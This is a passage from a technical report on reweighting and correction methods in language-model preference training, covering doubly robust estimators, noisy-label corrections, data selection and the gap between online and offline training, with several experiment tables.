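The cleanest test measures the estimator itself. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to write film reviews, used it to generate pairs of reviews, and labelled the pairs with a sentiment classifier, so they knew both the true preferences and the true old policy. They then estimated the win rate of a DPO-trained policy, using either the correct preference model and old policy or wrong versions of them. The wrong preference model predicted at random, and the wrong old policy was the model before fine-tuning. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated win rates.

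| Models | 500 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 2,000 pairs | 3,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.0022 | 0.0012 | 0.0007 | 0.0004 |
| Wrong preference model | 0.0249 | 0.0188 | 0.0168 | 0.0166 |
| Wrong old policy | 0.0669 | 0.0214 | 0.0134 | 0.0084 |
| Both wrong | 0.2652 | 0.0693 | 0.0433 | 0.0460 |

Having one correct model clearly helps. But when the preference model is wrong, the typical error hardly falls after 2,000 pairs and levels off at about 0.13, though by the theorem it should keep falling toward zero. The researchers clipped ratios at 100 in this case, which probably explains the remaining bias. When the old policy is wrong and the preference model is correct, the error does keep falling.

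The policy-training experiments used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for dialogue on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. GPT-4o mini judged the responses. On summarization, DRPO with a Bradley-Terry preference model beat seven variants of DPO, with win rates from 57.5% against ORPO to 98.5% against IPO. It also clearly beat PPO and standard DPO.

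On dialogue, the same version won 57% of comparisons with PPO and was about level with DPO. A version whose preference model allows circular preferences did best. On AlpacaEval 2 prompts, which are outside the training data, it performed about as well as three DPO variants designed for noisy labels.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the correction term because none of them tests DRPO without it. DPO and its variants used default settings, and a 98.5% win rate over IPO suggests that IPO was poorly tuned for the task. DRPO also trains on fresh responses, which the offline variants mostly don't. The comparison with PPO is closer, since both used the same reward model, but the two algorithms differ in other ways.

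The experiments also depart from the theory's assumption that the preference model is estimated from separate data. Xu and colleagues trained all the preference models on the same dataset to keep the comparison fair, and they do not describe any sample splitting.

### An auxiliary model that reduces variance

An earlier method from an overlapping team applies a similar correction to the training loss instead of the win rate. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, call it variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO). It trains a flexible auxiliary preference model first, then uses it to help fit a simpler primary model, which can be a reward model or a DPO policy. The loss is

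(loss with the recorded labels) − (loss with predicted labels on the same pairs) + (loss with predicted labels on fresh pairs).

VRPO samples fresh pairs from the reference policy instead of reweighting, so it needs no importance ratios. If the reference policy also generated the dataset, the last two terms cancel on average, whatever the auxiliary model predicts. If the auxiliary model is correct, the first two terms cancel on average, leaving correctly labelled fresh pairs.

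Ye and colleagues prove that the method reduces variance when the primary model is misspecified but gives no large-sample gain when it is correct. The residual test explains why. If the model is correct, each pair's average gradient is zero at the solution, so it doesn't matter which pairs the dataset contains. If the model is misspecified, the gradients cancel only across pairs, so the estimate depends on which pairs were sampled. The fresh pairs remove this source of noise.

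They do not remove the compromise. VRPO converges to the same policy as the original loss would with unlimited data. In the earlier example of three responses and one parameter, if the fresh pairs followed the same unbalanced distribution as the data, VRPO would reach the harmful solution of t = 0.40 more reliably.

On the Anthropic dialogue data, GPT-4o mini preferred VRPO's responses to DPO's in 78% to 81% of comparisons, depending on the sampling temperature. VRPO used a hinge loss because the usual logistic loss made gradients explode. DPO with a hinge loss did worse than ordinary DPO, so the change of loss does not explain the gain. Gains on summarization were modest, which Ye and colleagues attribute to a reference model trained only on preferred summaries.

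The version with a separate reward model won 48% to 64% of comparisons with PPO, a much smaller gain than the one over DPO. VRPO also trains on extra pairs with predicted labels, so part of its advantage over DPO may come from the additional data rather than lower variance.

### Correcting AI labels with a few human ones

The same construction can combine cheap labels from an AI judge with a smaller set of human labels. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose a debiased form of DPO, which they call DB-DPO. It computes the DPO loss on the AI-labelled pairs, then subtracts an estimate of the bias:

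the average over human-labelled pairs of w · (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label).

The weight w is the pair's importance ratio, which is needed because the human-labelled pairs come from a different model than the AI-labelled ones.

When the two labels agree, the bracket is zero. When they disagree, the two logistic losses differ by m, which is β times the margin in favour of the human's choice. Each disagreement therefore adds −w · m to the loss, which pushes the policy toward the human's choice with a strength that depends only on w. In DPO, a built-in factor weakens this push as the margin grows, but here the push stays constant. A flexible enough policy could keep lowering the loss by widening those margins, so stopping early is probably more important here than in ordinary DPO.

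Xia and colleagues tested the method with deliberately biased AI judges that agreed with the target labels only 63% to 67% of the time. By default, 20% of the pairs had target labels. A sentiment model supplied those labels for film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 stood in for human annotators on the other tasks. The table gives win rates in percent, measured against the initial model for sentiment and against responses in the dataset for the other tasks.

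| Task | Evaluator | DPO, mixed labels | DB-DPO | DPO, all target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Sentiment model | 83.1 | 86.8 | 89.9 |
| Summarization | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8 | 74.6 | 81.6 |
| Summarization | GPT-6 Luna | 71.9 | 74.1 | 77.2 |
| Dialogue | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0 | 59.7 | 64.5 |
| Dialogue | GPT-6 Luna | 53.8 | 55.4 | 58.9 |

DB-DPO did better than DPO on mixed labels in every row. However, each result comes from one trained policy, and the dialogue figures have margins of error of about 1.9 points. GPT-6 Luna was not used in training, so its judgments are the better test of whether the gains go beyond agreement with Haiku.

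The importance weights contributed little. On summarization, setting the estimated ratios to 1 still gave 74.0% under Haiku, so the correction without weights accounted for 2.2 points of the 2.8-point gain. The remaining 0.6 points are within the margin of error.

A second method, DIPO, is closer to DRPO. It uses the AI judge as the preference model and human labels for the correction. On summarization, its win rate under Haiku was 69.8%, compared with 65.6% for online IPO, but under GPT-6 Luna it was 67.0%, compared with 67.7%. DIPO clips each weight to between 0.8 and 1.25, which keeps the effective sample size at 95% or more of the full data. Widening the range to between 0.7 and 1.43 lowered both win rates. Xia and colleagues analyse the method with unclipped weights, so their experiments again test a much milder correction than their theory covers.

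DIPO+, a variant with an extra term for the human labels, reached 75.8% and 72.2%. This term also halves the effective strength of the KL penalty, so the additional gain may not come from the human labels alone.

### When removing all the bias costs too much

A fully unbiased correction can be a poor choice when human labels are scarce. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that an unlimited supply of AI labels cannot bring the variance of an unbiased gradient below

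S/n,

where n is the number of human labels in the batch and S is the part of the variance in human-labelled gradients that AI-labelled gradients cannot predict. The only general escape is to accept some bias.

Their estimator gives the human correction a weight a between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 is unbiased, while a weight of 0 trusts the AI labels completely. If B is the bias in the AI-labelled gradient and AI labels are unlimited, the best weight and the resulting mean squared error are

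a = B²/(B² + S/n) and error = a · S/n.

Suppose S is 1 and the batch has 100 human labels, so the unbiased method has an error of at least 0.01. If B is 0.05, the best weight is 0.2 and the error falls to 0.002. If B is 0.5, the best weight is 0.96 and the error is 0.0096, almost the same as the unbiased method's. A partial correction is therefore useful mainly when the AI judge has little bias, since the full correction is nearly as accurate when the bias is large.

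B and S are unknown in advance, so ABC-Align estimates them during training. Frankel and colleagues report that it outperforms earlier unbiased corrections when human labels are scarce, in experiments on reward models, DPO and GRPO with models of up to 3 billion parameters.

### Where the correction fails

Double robustness offers no protection when both models are wrong, and the doubly robust estimate can then be worse than the direct one. In the first example, suppose the developer believes the old policy picked A 20% of the time, when it actually picked A half the time. The assumed ratios are 4.5 and 0.125, and with a preference model that always predicts 0.5, the doubly robust estimate is 0.72. It misses the true 0.58 by 0.14, while the direct method misses by 0.08. Importance sampling alone gives 1.38, which is above the maximum possible win rate of 1.

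In language-model training, the preference model and the estimated policy can easily both be wrong. Many public datasets come from unknown models, and small errors in an estimated policy accumulate over a long response. If the estimate gives each token a probability 1% too low, the importance ratio for a 200-token response is too large by a factor of about 7.5. The preference model often learns from the same data, so both may be least accurate on the same rare responses.

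Heavy-tailed ratios remain a problem even when the probabilities are exact. They affect DRPO less than methods that weight whole pairs, because the opponent in each comparison already comes from the old policy and each ratio covers only one response. But the effective share of the data still shrinks quickly as responses get longer. Xu and colleagues list high variance as a limitation when the policies differ substantially, and say that clipping only partly solves it.

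The correction also can't fix the preference model's errors on responses that the old policy never produced. Suppose the new policy gives such a response 20% of the time, and the preference model overstates its chance of winning by 0.4. The estimated win rate is then too high by 0.08, and the error can't be detected from the labelled pairs because none of them contains that response. Training makes this worse, since the direct part of the gradient pushes the new policy toward responses that the preference model overrates. Only new labels on the new policy's own responses can correct those errors.

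## Weights for unreliable or uninformative pairs

Most of the weights so far correct for which model wrote the responses. A developer may also want to weight a pair by how likely its label is to be right, or by how much the model can learn from it. These weights can't be computed as a ratio of known probabilities, so the developer has to estimate them, usually without seeing the correct labels.

### What flipped labels do to the margin

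In the simplest model of label errors, every label has the same probability e of pointing the wrong way. If response 1 truly wins with probability q, it wins in the data with probability

(1 − e)q + e(1 − q) = e + (1 − 2e)q.

With unlimited data, DPO and a Bradley-Terry reward model both fit this distorted probability. For e = 0.2:

| True chance of winning | Chance in the data | True log-odds | Fitted log-odds |
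|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 73% | 64% | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 88% | 73% | 2.00 | 0.99 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

The better response stays ahead as long as the flip rate e is below one half, so random flips mostly keep the policy closer to the reference model, much as a larger β would. But they shrink margins unequally. At e = 0.2, small log-odds fall by about 40%, while large ones cannot exceed log[(1 − e)/e], or 1.39. Preferences that followed Bradley-Terry before the flips therefore no longer do. For example, if the log-odds after flipping are 0.57 for A over B and 0.57 for B over C, Bradley-Terry implies 1.14 for A over C, but the flipped labels give 0.99. No policy can then fit every pair, so the solution depends on how often each pair appears, even if it didn't before.

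These figures assume many labels per pair. With one label each, a flexible policy eventually fits the wrong labels along with the right ones.

Estimates of e differ widely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a practical range of 5% to 20%. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites 20% to 40%, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset at 39%. The estimates may differ partly because the papers count different things as noise. If judges sincerely split 70 to 30, 30% of the labels go against the majority without being mistakes.

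### Down-weighting suspect labels or correcting the loss

If the developer knew which labels were flipped, giving them zero weight would remove the bias. Usually the developer can only see that a label looks odd. Suppose response 1 truly wins 90% of the time but wins only 74% of the time in the data. Giving the comparisons it loses a weight of 0.32 restores the 90%. For a true 60% preference with the same rate of flipped labels, the right weight is 0.85, and using 0.32 would inflate the preference to 80%. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* shows that the right weights depend on the true log-odds, which training is supposed to find.

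The corrected loss avoids this problem because it needs only e. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) applied it to DPO under the name rDPO. Writing ℓ for the ordinary loss, it is

[(1 − e) · ℓ(recorded label) − e · ℓ(reversed label)] / (1 − 2e).

At e = 0.2, this gives the coefficients of 1.33 and −0.33 mentioned earlier. The recorded label is right 80% of the time, so the average coefficient is 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1 for the true label and 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0 for the false one. On average, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels.

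The correction increases variance. At a flip rate of 20%, it replaces verdicts of 1 and 0 in the residual with 1.33 and −0.33. For a flip rate e, it multiplies the verdicts' variance by 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 2.8 at 20% and 25 at 40%. At the 20% rate, the corrected estimate of the winning probability has a lower mean squared error than the uncorrected one once there are 14 labels for the 90% preference. For the 60% preference, this takes 274 labels because the uncorrected estimate is less biased.

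Wang and colleagues use the same flip model differently. Their loss is, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded label, flips included:

−log[(1 − e) · σ(m) + e · σ(−m)],

where m is the reward model's score difference or DPO's βh. The next table gives the strength of each loss's push toward the recorded label when e = 0.2.

| m | DPO | Corrected loss | Flip-aware loss |
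|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 1.327 | 0.020 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 1.214 | 0.232 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.453 | 0.086 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.340 | 0.005 |

If e is right and one policy can fit every true preference, both remedies lead to the same solution in large samples, but during training they treat labels that contradict the model in opposite ways. The corrected loss gives these labels the most weight, and its weight on any pair never falls below 0.33. With one label per pair, a flexible policy can lower this loss indefinitely by widening margins, including those of mislabelled pairs. The flip-aware loss gives almost no weight to labels that strongly contradict the model, which protects against flips but also slows the correction of confident mistakes.

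Both methods need a value for e, the assumed flip rate. Wang and colleagues prove that setting it too high does no harm if every true preference is certain, but this does not hold for graded preferences. For example, if the labels contain no errors but the developer assumes a flip rate of 20%, a 60% preference becomes 67%, and any preference of 80% or more requires an infinite margin.

### Reliability-Weighted DPO

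A single flip rate treats every label alike. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, published in October, give each pair its own reliability w, between 0 and 1, and model the probability of the recorded label as

w · σ(m) + (1 − w) · σ(−m).

The other weights in this report multiply the loss, but w does not. Setting w to 1 gives ordinary DPO, setting it to 1/2 removes the pair's influence, and values below 1/2 push the policy toward the opposite of the recorded label.

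If w, the reliability of each label, were unconstrained, training could lower it for any label that disagreed with the model. RW-DPO therefore penalizes lowering w, which keeps it at exactly 1 unless the model contradicts the label by more than a set amount. Training begins with ordinary DPO, then alternates between computing w from the policy's margins and updating the policy with those values. Because margins grow during training, which would lower w for more and more labels, RW-DPO divides them by a robust measure of their spread before computing w.

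The procedure is circular, since the policy used to assess the labels was trained on them. If the first round learns a wrong rule from biased labels, correct labels will look like errors. The objective doesn't rule this out, because reversing every label and replacing every w with 1 − w leaves the likelihood unchanged. The initial DPO run therefore determines which of the two solutions the method reaches.

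Even knowing the true preferences would not be enough to find every flipped label. Luo and colleagues show that, if a label is as likely to be flipped as not, the best possible test for a flip is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|m|), where e is now the base of natural logarithms and m is the true log-odds. The error rate is 27% at log-odds of 1 and 12% at log-odds of 2. Finding every flip among n pairs requires log-odds of about log n. For 20,000 pairs that is 9.9, at which judges would pick the worse response only about once in 20,000 comparisons.

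Their consistency theorem shows that the estimated preference direction and reliabilities converge to their true values even when a constant share of labels is wrong. It applies to a linear model with a fixed number of features, in which preferences become ever more clear-cut as the dataset grows. It also assumes that the initial fit converges to the right direction, so it doesn't remove the circularity. Plain DPO can supply such a fit when label flips are random and the features are symmetric, but it may not when flips depend on the features. The researchers note that the theorem doesn't cover their language-model settings.

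In simulations of the linear model with random flips, RW-DPO reduced the relative error from 0.63 with DPO to 0.38, slightly better than rDPO's 0.41. Almost all of this improvement was in the size of the estimated preferences, because correcting for random flips can undo the shrinkage they cause but can't recover the information they destroy. The angle between the estimated and true directions was 0.383 radians with DPO and 0.378 with RW-DPO, compared with 0.150 with clean labels.

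For the language-model test, Luo and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, with three seeds per setting. The table gives win rates against DPO trained on the unflipped labels, as judged by a reward model. *PLC-DPO* (2026) mixes the losses for a correct, a reversed and a tied label according to each pair's margin. cDPO smooths the labels, treating each as 80% certain when the flip rate is 20%.

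| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO, true flip rate | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO, true flip rate | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

cDPO's poor result fits the flip model, because smoothing shrinks margins that the flips have already shrunk. The last two rows are harder to explain. RW-DPO's win rate did not fall as errors tripled, although it flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. If those flags were independent of everything else, discarding every flagged pair would lower a flip rate of 20% only to about 16.5%.

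PLC-DPO did just as well without identifying the flipped pairs. Those pairs received 10%, 20% and 30% of its correction, exactly what chance would give. Both methods also beat DPO without added label flips. Errors already in UltraFeedback might explain that, but PLC-DPO's results show that a method can gain a lot here without telling wrong labels from right ones.

### Learning the weights without clean labels

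PACMR-DPO, the meta-reweighted DPO method from July 2026, trains the small weighting network described earlier by checking whether the policy's preferences stay the same when a prompt is reworded. After a trial update, it rewords a prompt by translating it into Chinese and back into English. If the policy preferred one response with at least 60% confidence under the original wording, that preference becomes the target for the reworded prompt. The network then adjusts the weights to make the policy's preferences match across the two wordings.

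This needs no clean labels, but consistency is not accuracy. A policy that always prefers the longer response will do so under both wordings.

Llama 2 7B was trained for one epoch, and GPT-5.1 compared its responses to 800 prompts with those of a model trained with DPO on the same flipped labels. Some comparisons were ties.

| Task | Flip rate | Mean weight, correct labels | Mean weight, flipped labels | Wins | Losses |
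|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 61.6% | 14.0% |
| Summarization | 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 61.1% | 8.5% |
| Summarization | 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 61.1% | 11.6% |
| Dialogue | 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 65.1% | 20.3% |
| Dialogue | 30% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 74.0% | 13.3% |
| Dialogue | 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 40.6% | 16.6% |

The network separated correct from flipped labels quite well on summarization with 20% of labels flipped. On dialogue with 40% flipped, it hardly separated them, yet the policy still won more than twice as often as it lost, so something else must explain much of that gain. Part of the explanation may be the general shape of the weights, which reduces the influence of labels that disagree with the model's preference. A policy trained with the fixed formula σ(m) as the weight, and no learned network, won 37.5% of comparisons on dialogue at 40% and slightly outperformed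 the network on summarization at 30%.

### The same weights, shuffled

A permutation control, which shuffles the weights, can separate these explanations. Yuan, Lin and colleagues ran one in September 2026, in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, to study the related question of whether training on human preferences makes a model's responses less like those people write.

The researchers used weighted maximum likelihood rather than DPO. They trained models to imitate several human-written responses to each prompt, giving more weight to responses that readers had voted for. For a prompt with two responses, the strongest setting gave the favourite a weight of 0.88 and the other 0.12. They trained a Qwen and a Llama model on two datasets each. For each of the four combinations of model and dataset, they also trained ten models with the same weights shuffled among the responses to each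 prompt.

Compared with equal weighting, the real weights made the models assign lower probability to new human responses, but all 40 shuffles lowered it at least as much. The real weights also improved the fit to human preferences more than any shuffle did. The loss of human likeness thus came from unequal weighting itself, while the gain in preference fit came from which responses had the larger weights.

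The mathematics of the training target predicts the first result. The KL divergence of the weighted distribution from equal weights depends only on the set of weights, not on which response gets which weight. With two responses weighted 0.88 and 0.12, it is 0.43 whichever weight the favourite has. The control shows that random numbers reproduce the effect, which a reader would probably otherwise have attributed to the content of human preferences.

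Yuan and colleagues also trained models with DPO, but used shuffling only in the maximum-likelihood experiment. For PACMR-DPO, a developer could record the weights at each step, then train again with those weights shuffled across pairs. Shuffling only among pairs with similar margins would test whether the weights carry any information beyond the margin.

### Which pairs are worth training on

A correctly labeled pair can still be uninformative or unhelpful for training. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures a pair's influence as the dot product of its gradient and the average gradient on held-out pairs. A large positive value means a gradient step on the pair should also reduce the held-out loss.

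In one experiment, researchers sorted 5,000 pairs into thirds by influence and continued training two small models on each third. Training on the middle third steadily lowered the loss on test pairs. Training on the lowest third raised it. Training on the highest third lowered it at first and then raised it, because the model kept widening a few margins at the expense of many others.

Computing influence took about 10 hours even for a 1-billion-parameter model, so the researchers replaced it with two scores that took 5 minutes. One is the pair's implicit reward margin. The other is the difference between the pair's loss under the current model and under a copy trained on the held-out pairs. They kept the pairs that fell in the middle range on both scores. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates against each model before preference training.

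| Training pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4% | 63.9% |
| Random 64% | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| 64% chosen by GPT-4 scores | 81.1% | 63.8% |
| 64% chosen by an outside reward model | 83.8% | 69.4% |
| 64% chosen by the two model-based scores | 87.1% | 71.5% |
| Only the pairs those scores rejected | 61.2% | 58.3% |

Selecting pairs means weighting each one by 0 or 1, so the random 64% serves as the shuffled control. The choice of pairs clearly mattered here. GPT-4's scores helped Llama but not Qwen, and the pairs selected for different models overlapped more when the models came from the same family. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a pair's value depends partly on the model being trained, so a fixed quality score can't capture it. Their scores have the same circularity as RW-DPO, although the held-out labels provide some outside check.

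Some methods weight single tokens instead of pairs. *TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) estimates each token's reward from how much more probable it is under a model trained toward good responses than under one trained toward bad ones, and limits the estimate to control variance. It calls this importance sampling, where the target is an imagined dataset in which every token has the same expected reward, not the current policy's output. *GAW-PO* (October 2026) compares gradients instead. It averaged 42.0 across 11 benchmarks, against 41.3 for TIS-DPO and 41.0 for DPO, but its learning rate was five times theirs. The controls mentioned earlier are more informative. At a β of 0.002, where ordinary DPO collapses, the gradient-based weights averaged 47.8, a constant weight of 0.49 on every rejected token averaged 45.7, and random weights averaged 44.5. Most of the improvement over DPO therefore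 came from penalizing rejected tokens less. Such token weights also act inside the margin rather than on the residual, so they change the solution even when the policy can fit every pair.

### How errors reach the policy in each route

In direct alignment, a wrong weight or label affects the policy at the next update. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports the effects of label noise in a task where a Llama 3 8B model wrote reward functions for scheduling health workers. Without added noise, plain DPO did better than the robust methods. As noise increased, plain DPO fell behind DPO-PRO, the paper's own method, and began to favour unusual readings of ambiguous instructions. The researchers attribute this preference to accidental correlations in the noisy labels.

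Because a reward model scores many responses with the same parameters, random label flips in different pairs partly cancel before the policy is trained. The remaining effect is mainly the score shrinkage shown in the first table. Shrunken scores act like a stronger KL penalty, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation would largely undo the shrinkage.

Policy training then raises the probability of responses with high scores, including those scored too high by mistake. Suppose averaging leaves independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the scores of 1,000 equally good responses. The highest-scoring one is overrated by about 0.32 on average, and training makes it more likely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* reports that reward models memorize wrong labels and that the policy exploits the resulting errors without producing better responses.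 Any correction has to come before reinforcement learning, which uses only the prompts, as Wang and colleagues point out, and so leaves no labelled pairs to reweight.

Most experiments on either route flip a fixed share of labels at random, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) does for reward models. Random errors are the easiest kind to average out. In real data, according to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, complex and ambiguous prompts attract more disagreement, so correcting with a single flip rate overcorrects on easy prompts and undercorrects on hard ones. Errors that follow a feature of the responses are even worse. In simulations where Luo and colleagues tied the flips to an irrelevant feature, DPO's estimated direction was off by 0.59 radians and RW-DPO's by 0.57, compared with 0.15 for clean labels.

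## What reweighting cannot replace

Reweighting only changes how much existing examples influence training, so if the behaviour policy rarely or never wrote the responses that matter, the developer needs new responses.

### One response in 100,000

Suppose the behaviour policy produces a certain kind of response once in 100,000 times, and the target policy produces it 10% of the time. The support condition holds, and the importance ratio is 10,000. A dataset the size of UltraFeedback has about 63,000 pairs, or 126,000 responses, so on average it contains about 1.26 of this kind.

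If these responses earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, the target policy's true average reward is 0.10. The importance-weighted estimate depends almost entirely on luck:

| Appearances in the data | Chance | Estimated reward | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 0 | 126,000 |
| 1 | 36% | 0.08 | 152 |
| 2 | 23% | 0.16 | 89 |
| 3 or more | 13% | 0.24 or more | about 70 or fewer |

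The effective sample size looks perfect in the first row, even though the data contain nothing relevant. The only sign of a problem is that the ratios average 0.9 instead of 1.

Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value would take about 5 million pairs from the existing data, or about 1,000 fresh responses from the target policy. Capping the ratio at 10 would make the estimate vary less, but it would average about 0.0001, a thousandth of the true value. The labels can also be misleading. If judges prefer this kind of response 80% of the time and the data contain only one example, there is a one in five chance that its label goes against the majority preference, and the weight multiplies that label's contribution by 10,000.

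### How much coverage each route needs

Coverage is how well the behaviour policy's responses represent those a trained policy might give. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) measures it by the largest importance ratio, assuming that the reference policy generated the data.

Offline methods such as DPO provably need global coverage, which means that the ratio of a policy's response probabilities to the reference policy's must be bounded for every possible policy. Because a policy could put all its probability on any one response, the reference must give every response at least some minimum probability. Online reinforcement learning needs this bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

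Their counterexample has three responses. Suppose the reference produces the first two equally often and never produces the third. DPO then underestimates the rewards of the first two by only 0.01 each. The difference between those rewards is exactly right, so the DPO loss is at its minimum. But with β = 0.1, each of these two responses has e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, of the probability it should have. The remaining 9.5% goes to the third response, however bad it is, and the KL divergence from the reference is infinite.

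Online training would sample the third response and penalize it. If the learned rewards lie between −R and R, the best policy's average reward can exceed the reference policy's by at most 2R, so its KL divergence from the reference cannot exceed 2R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20.

This guarantee is weaker than it looks. Even a KL divergence of 5 allows a policy to assign 10% probability to a response that the reference produces about twice in 10²³ samples. The argument also holds only if the learned reward is bounded. That assumption is reasonable because developers often clip or normalize rewards, but the reward model can still overrate the third response within those bounds.

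### Fresh samples without labels

Song and colleagues use this analysis to design Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which is unrelated to the earlier HyPO method that changes DPO's reference term. Each step computes the DPO loss on labelled offline pairs, then samples responses from the current policy to estimate the KL penalty. The sampled responses don't need labels or a reward model.

IS-DPO is meant to restore the same penalty by weighting old pairs. It would fail in the counterexample because no pair contains the third response. The hybrid method can detect that response once the policy starts to produce it.

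The researchers tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with three seeds and GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model | DPO win rate | Hybrid win rate | DPO's KL divergence | Hybrid's KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 42.2% ± 2.5 | 46.4% ± 2.4 | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.4% ± 0.4 | 50.5% ± 1.9 | 69.0 | 49.0 |

For the chat experiments, they trained the last four layers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with the hybrid method. On MT-Bench, another chat test, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while the hybrid method left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

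The hybrid method still had a lower win rate than PPO on summarization. Song and colleagues suggest that their theory may leave out some benefits of online training, such as a reward model that generalizes better than DPO's implicit reward.

### Learning about responses outside the data

A response can gain probability without appearing in the data, because a language model shares parameters across responses. Song and colleagues construct a case with linear features in which DPO raises the probability of the best response, which is absent from the data, without raising the probability of any response in the data.

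Such extrapolation can also be wrong. In the earlier example with three levels of detail and true rewards of 0, 1 and 0, suppose the data compare only levels 1 and 2. A model whose reward changes by a fixed amount per level would learn an increase of 1 and rank level 3 highest. Reweighting the pairs would not correct this, but adding a few comparisons of levels 2 and 3 would.

### The 2024 experiments on the online-offline gap

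Tang and colleagues ran the best-known tests of why online training does better than offline training. They trained 770-million-parameter policies on four datasets and treated the preferences of an 11-billion-parameter model as ground truth. Online and offline training started with the same labelled pairs. The online runs used a smaller preference model, fitted to those pairs, to label new responses.

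The researchers compared policies at equal KL divergence from the initial policy, because a policy that has moved further has had more opportunity to improve or overoptimize. Online training generally gave a higher win rate at the same divergence, and a higher peak on all four datasets. They then tested five explanations for this gap.

**Coverage.** The researchers saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy offline on them. This hardly improved performance over ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena dataset. Replaying the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, so the order mattered as well as the content, though a little shuffling did no harm.

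**Response quality.** Offline training on pairs from the final online policy gave win rates only slightly above the initial policy's. Pairs with at least one response from the initial policy worked better, even though that policy was weaker.

**Accuracy at ranking pairs.** The separate preference model ranked pairs more accurately than the offline policies did. But among offline policies, more accurate ranking was not associated with better responses. The online policies generated better responses while ranking the original pairs no better than chance.

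The gap between online and offline training remained on most datasets when the researchers replaced the IPO loss with simple imitation of the preferred response. With imitation, however, shuffled online data did about as well as online training, so coverage may explain the gap in that case.

Increasing the policy's size narrowed the gap only slowly. The difference between online training and training on shuffled online data shrank faster on two of three tasks, which suggests that coverage matters more at larger scale.

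The shuffled dataset is a good place to try weighting because it already contains the right responses. A weight based on the current policy could emphasize early pairs early in training and later pairs later. Tang and colleagues did not test this. A developer would also have to run online training first to get this dataset.

### Newer comparisons

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often the model generating responses received the latest parameters. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct with DPO, using a reward model to label chat responses and a program to check mathematics answers. In the offline runs, the initial model generated all the responses. They report length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for chat and accuracy on Math500 for mathematics.

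| Training | Chat | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | – | 58.9% |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| DPO, refreshed every update | 83.1% | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 58.1% |

Occasional refreshing achieved nearly all the gain. On chat, though, refreshing only every 100 updates was unstable.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain why repeated sampling helps. Each round moves the policy closer to the target, so its next responses are more informative. They study a linear policy that can represent the target, with Bradley-Terry preferences. Let C be the coverage cost of the initial policy, R the largest distance between the initial and target parameters, and e the permitted error. Leaving out constants and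 some logarithmic factors, the numbers of pairs needed are

offline: C/e²

on-policy: the larger of R²/e² and C · log(R/e).

With C = 10,000, R = 5 and e = 0.1, these are 1 million for offline training and about 39,000 for on-policy training. Offline training multiplies the coverage term by the amount of data needed to reach full precision, whereas on-policy training multiplies it only by the number of rounds, which grows slowly as the target error shrinks.

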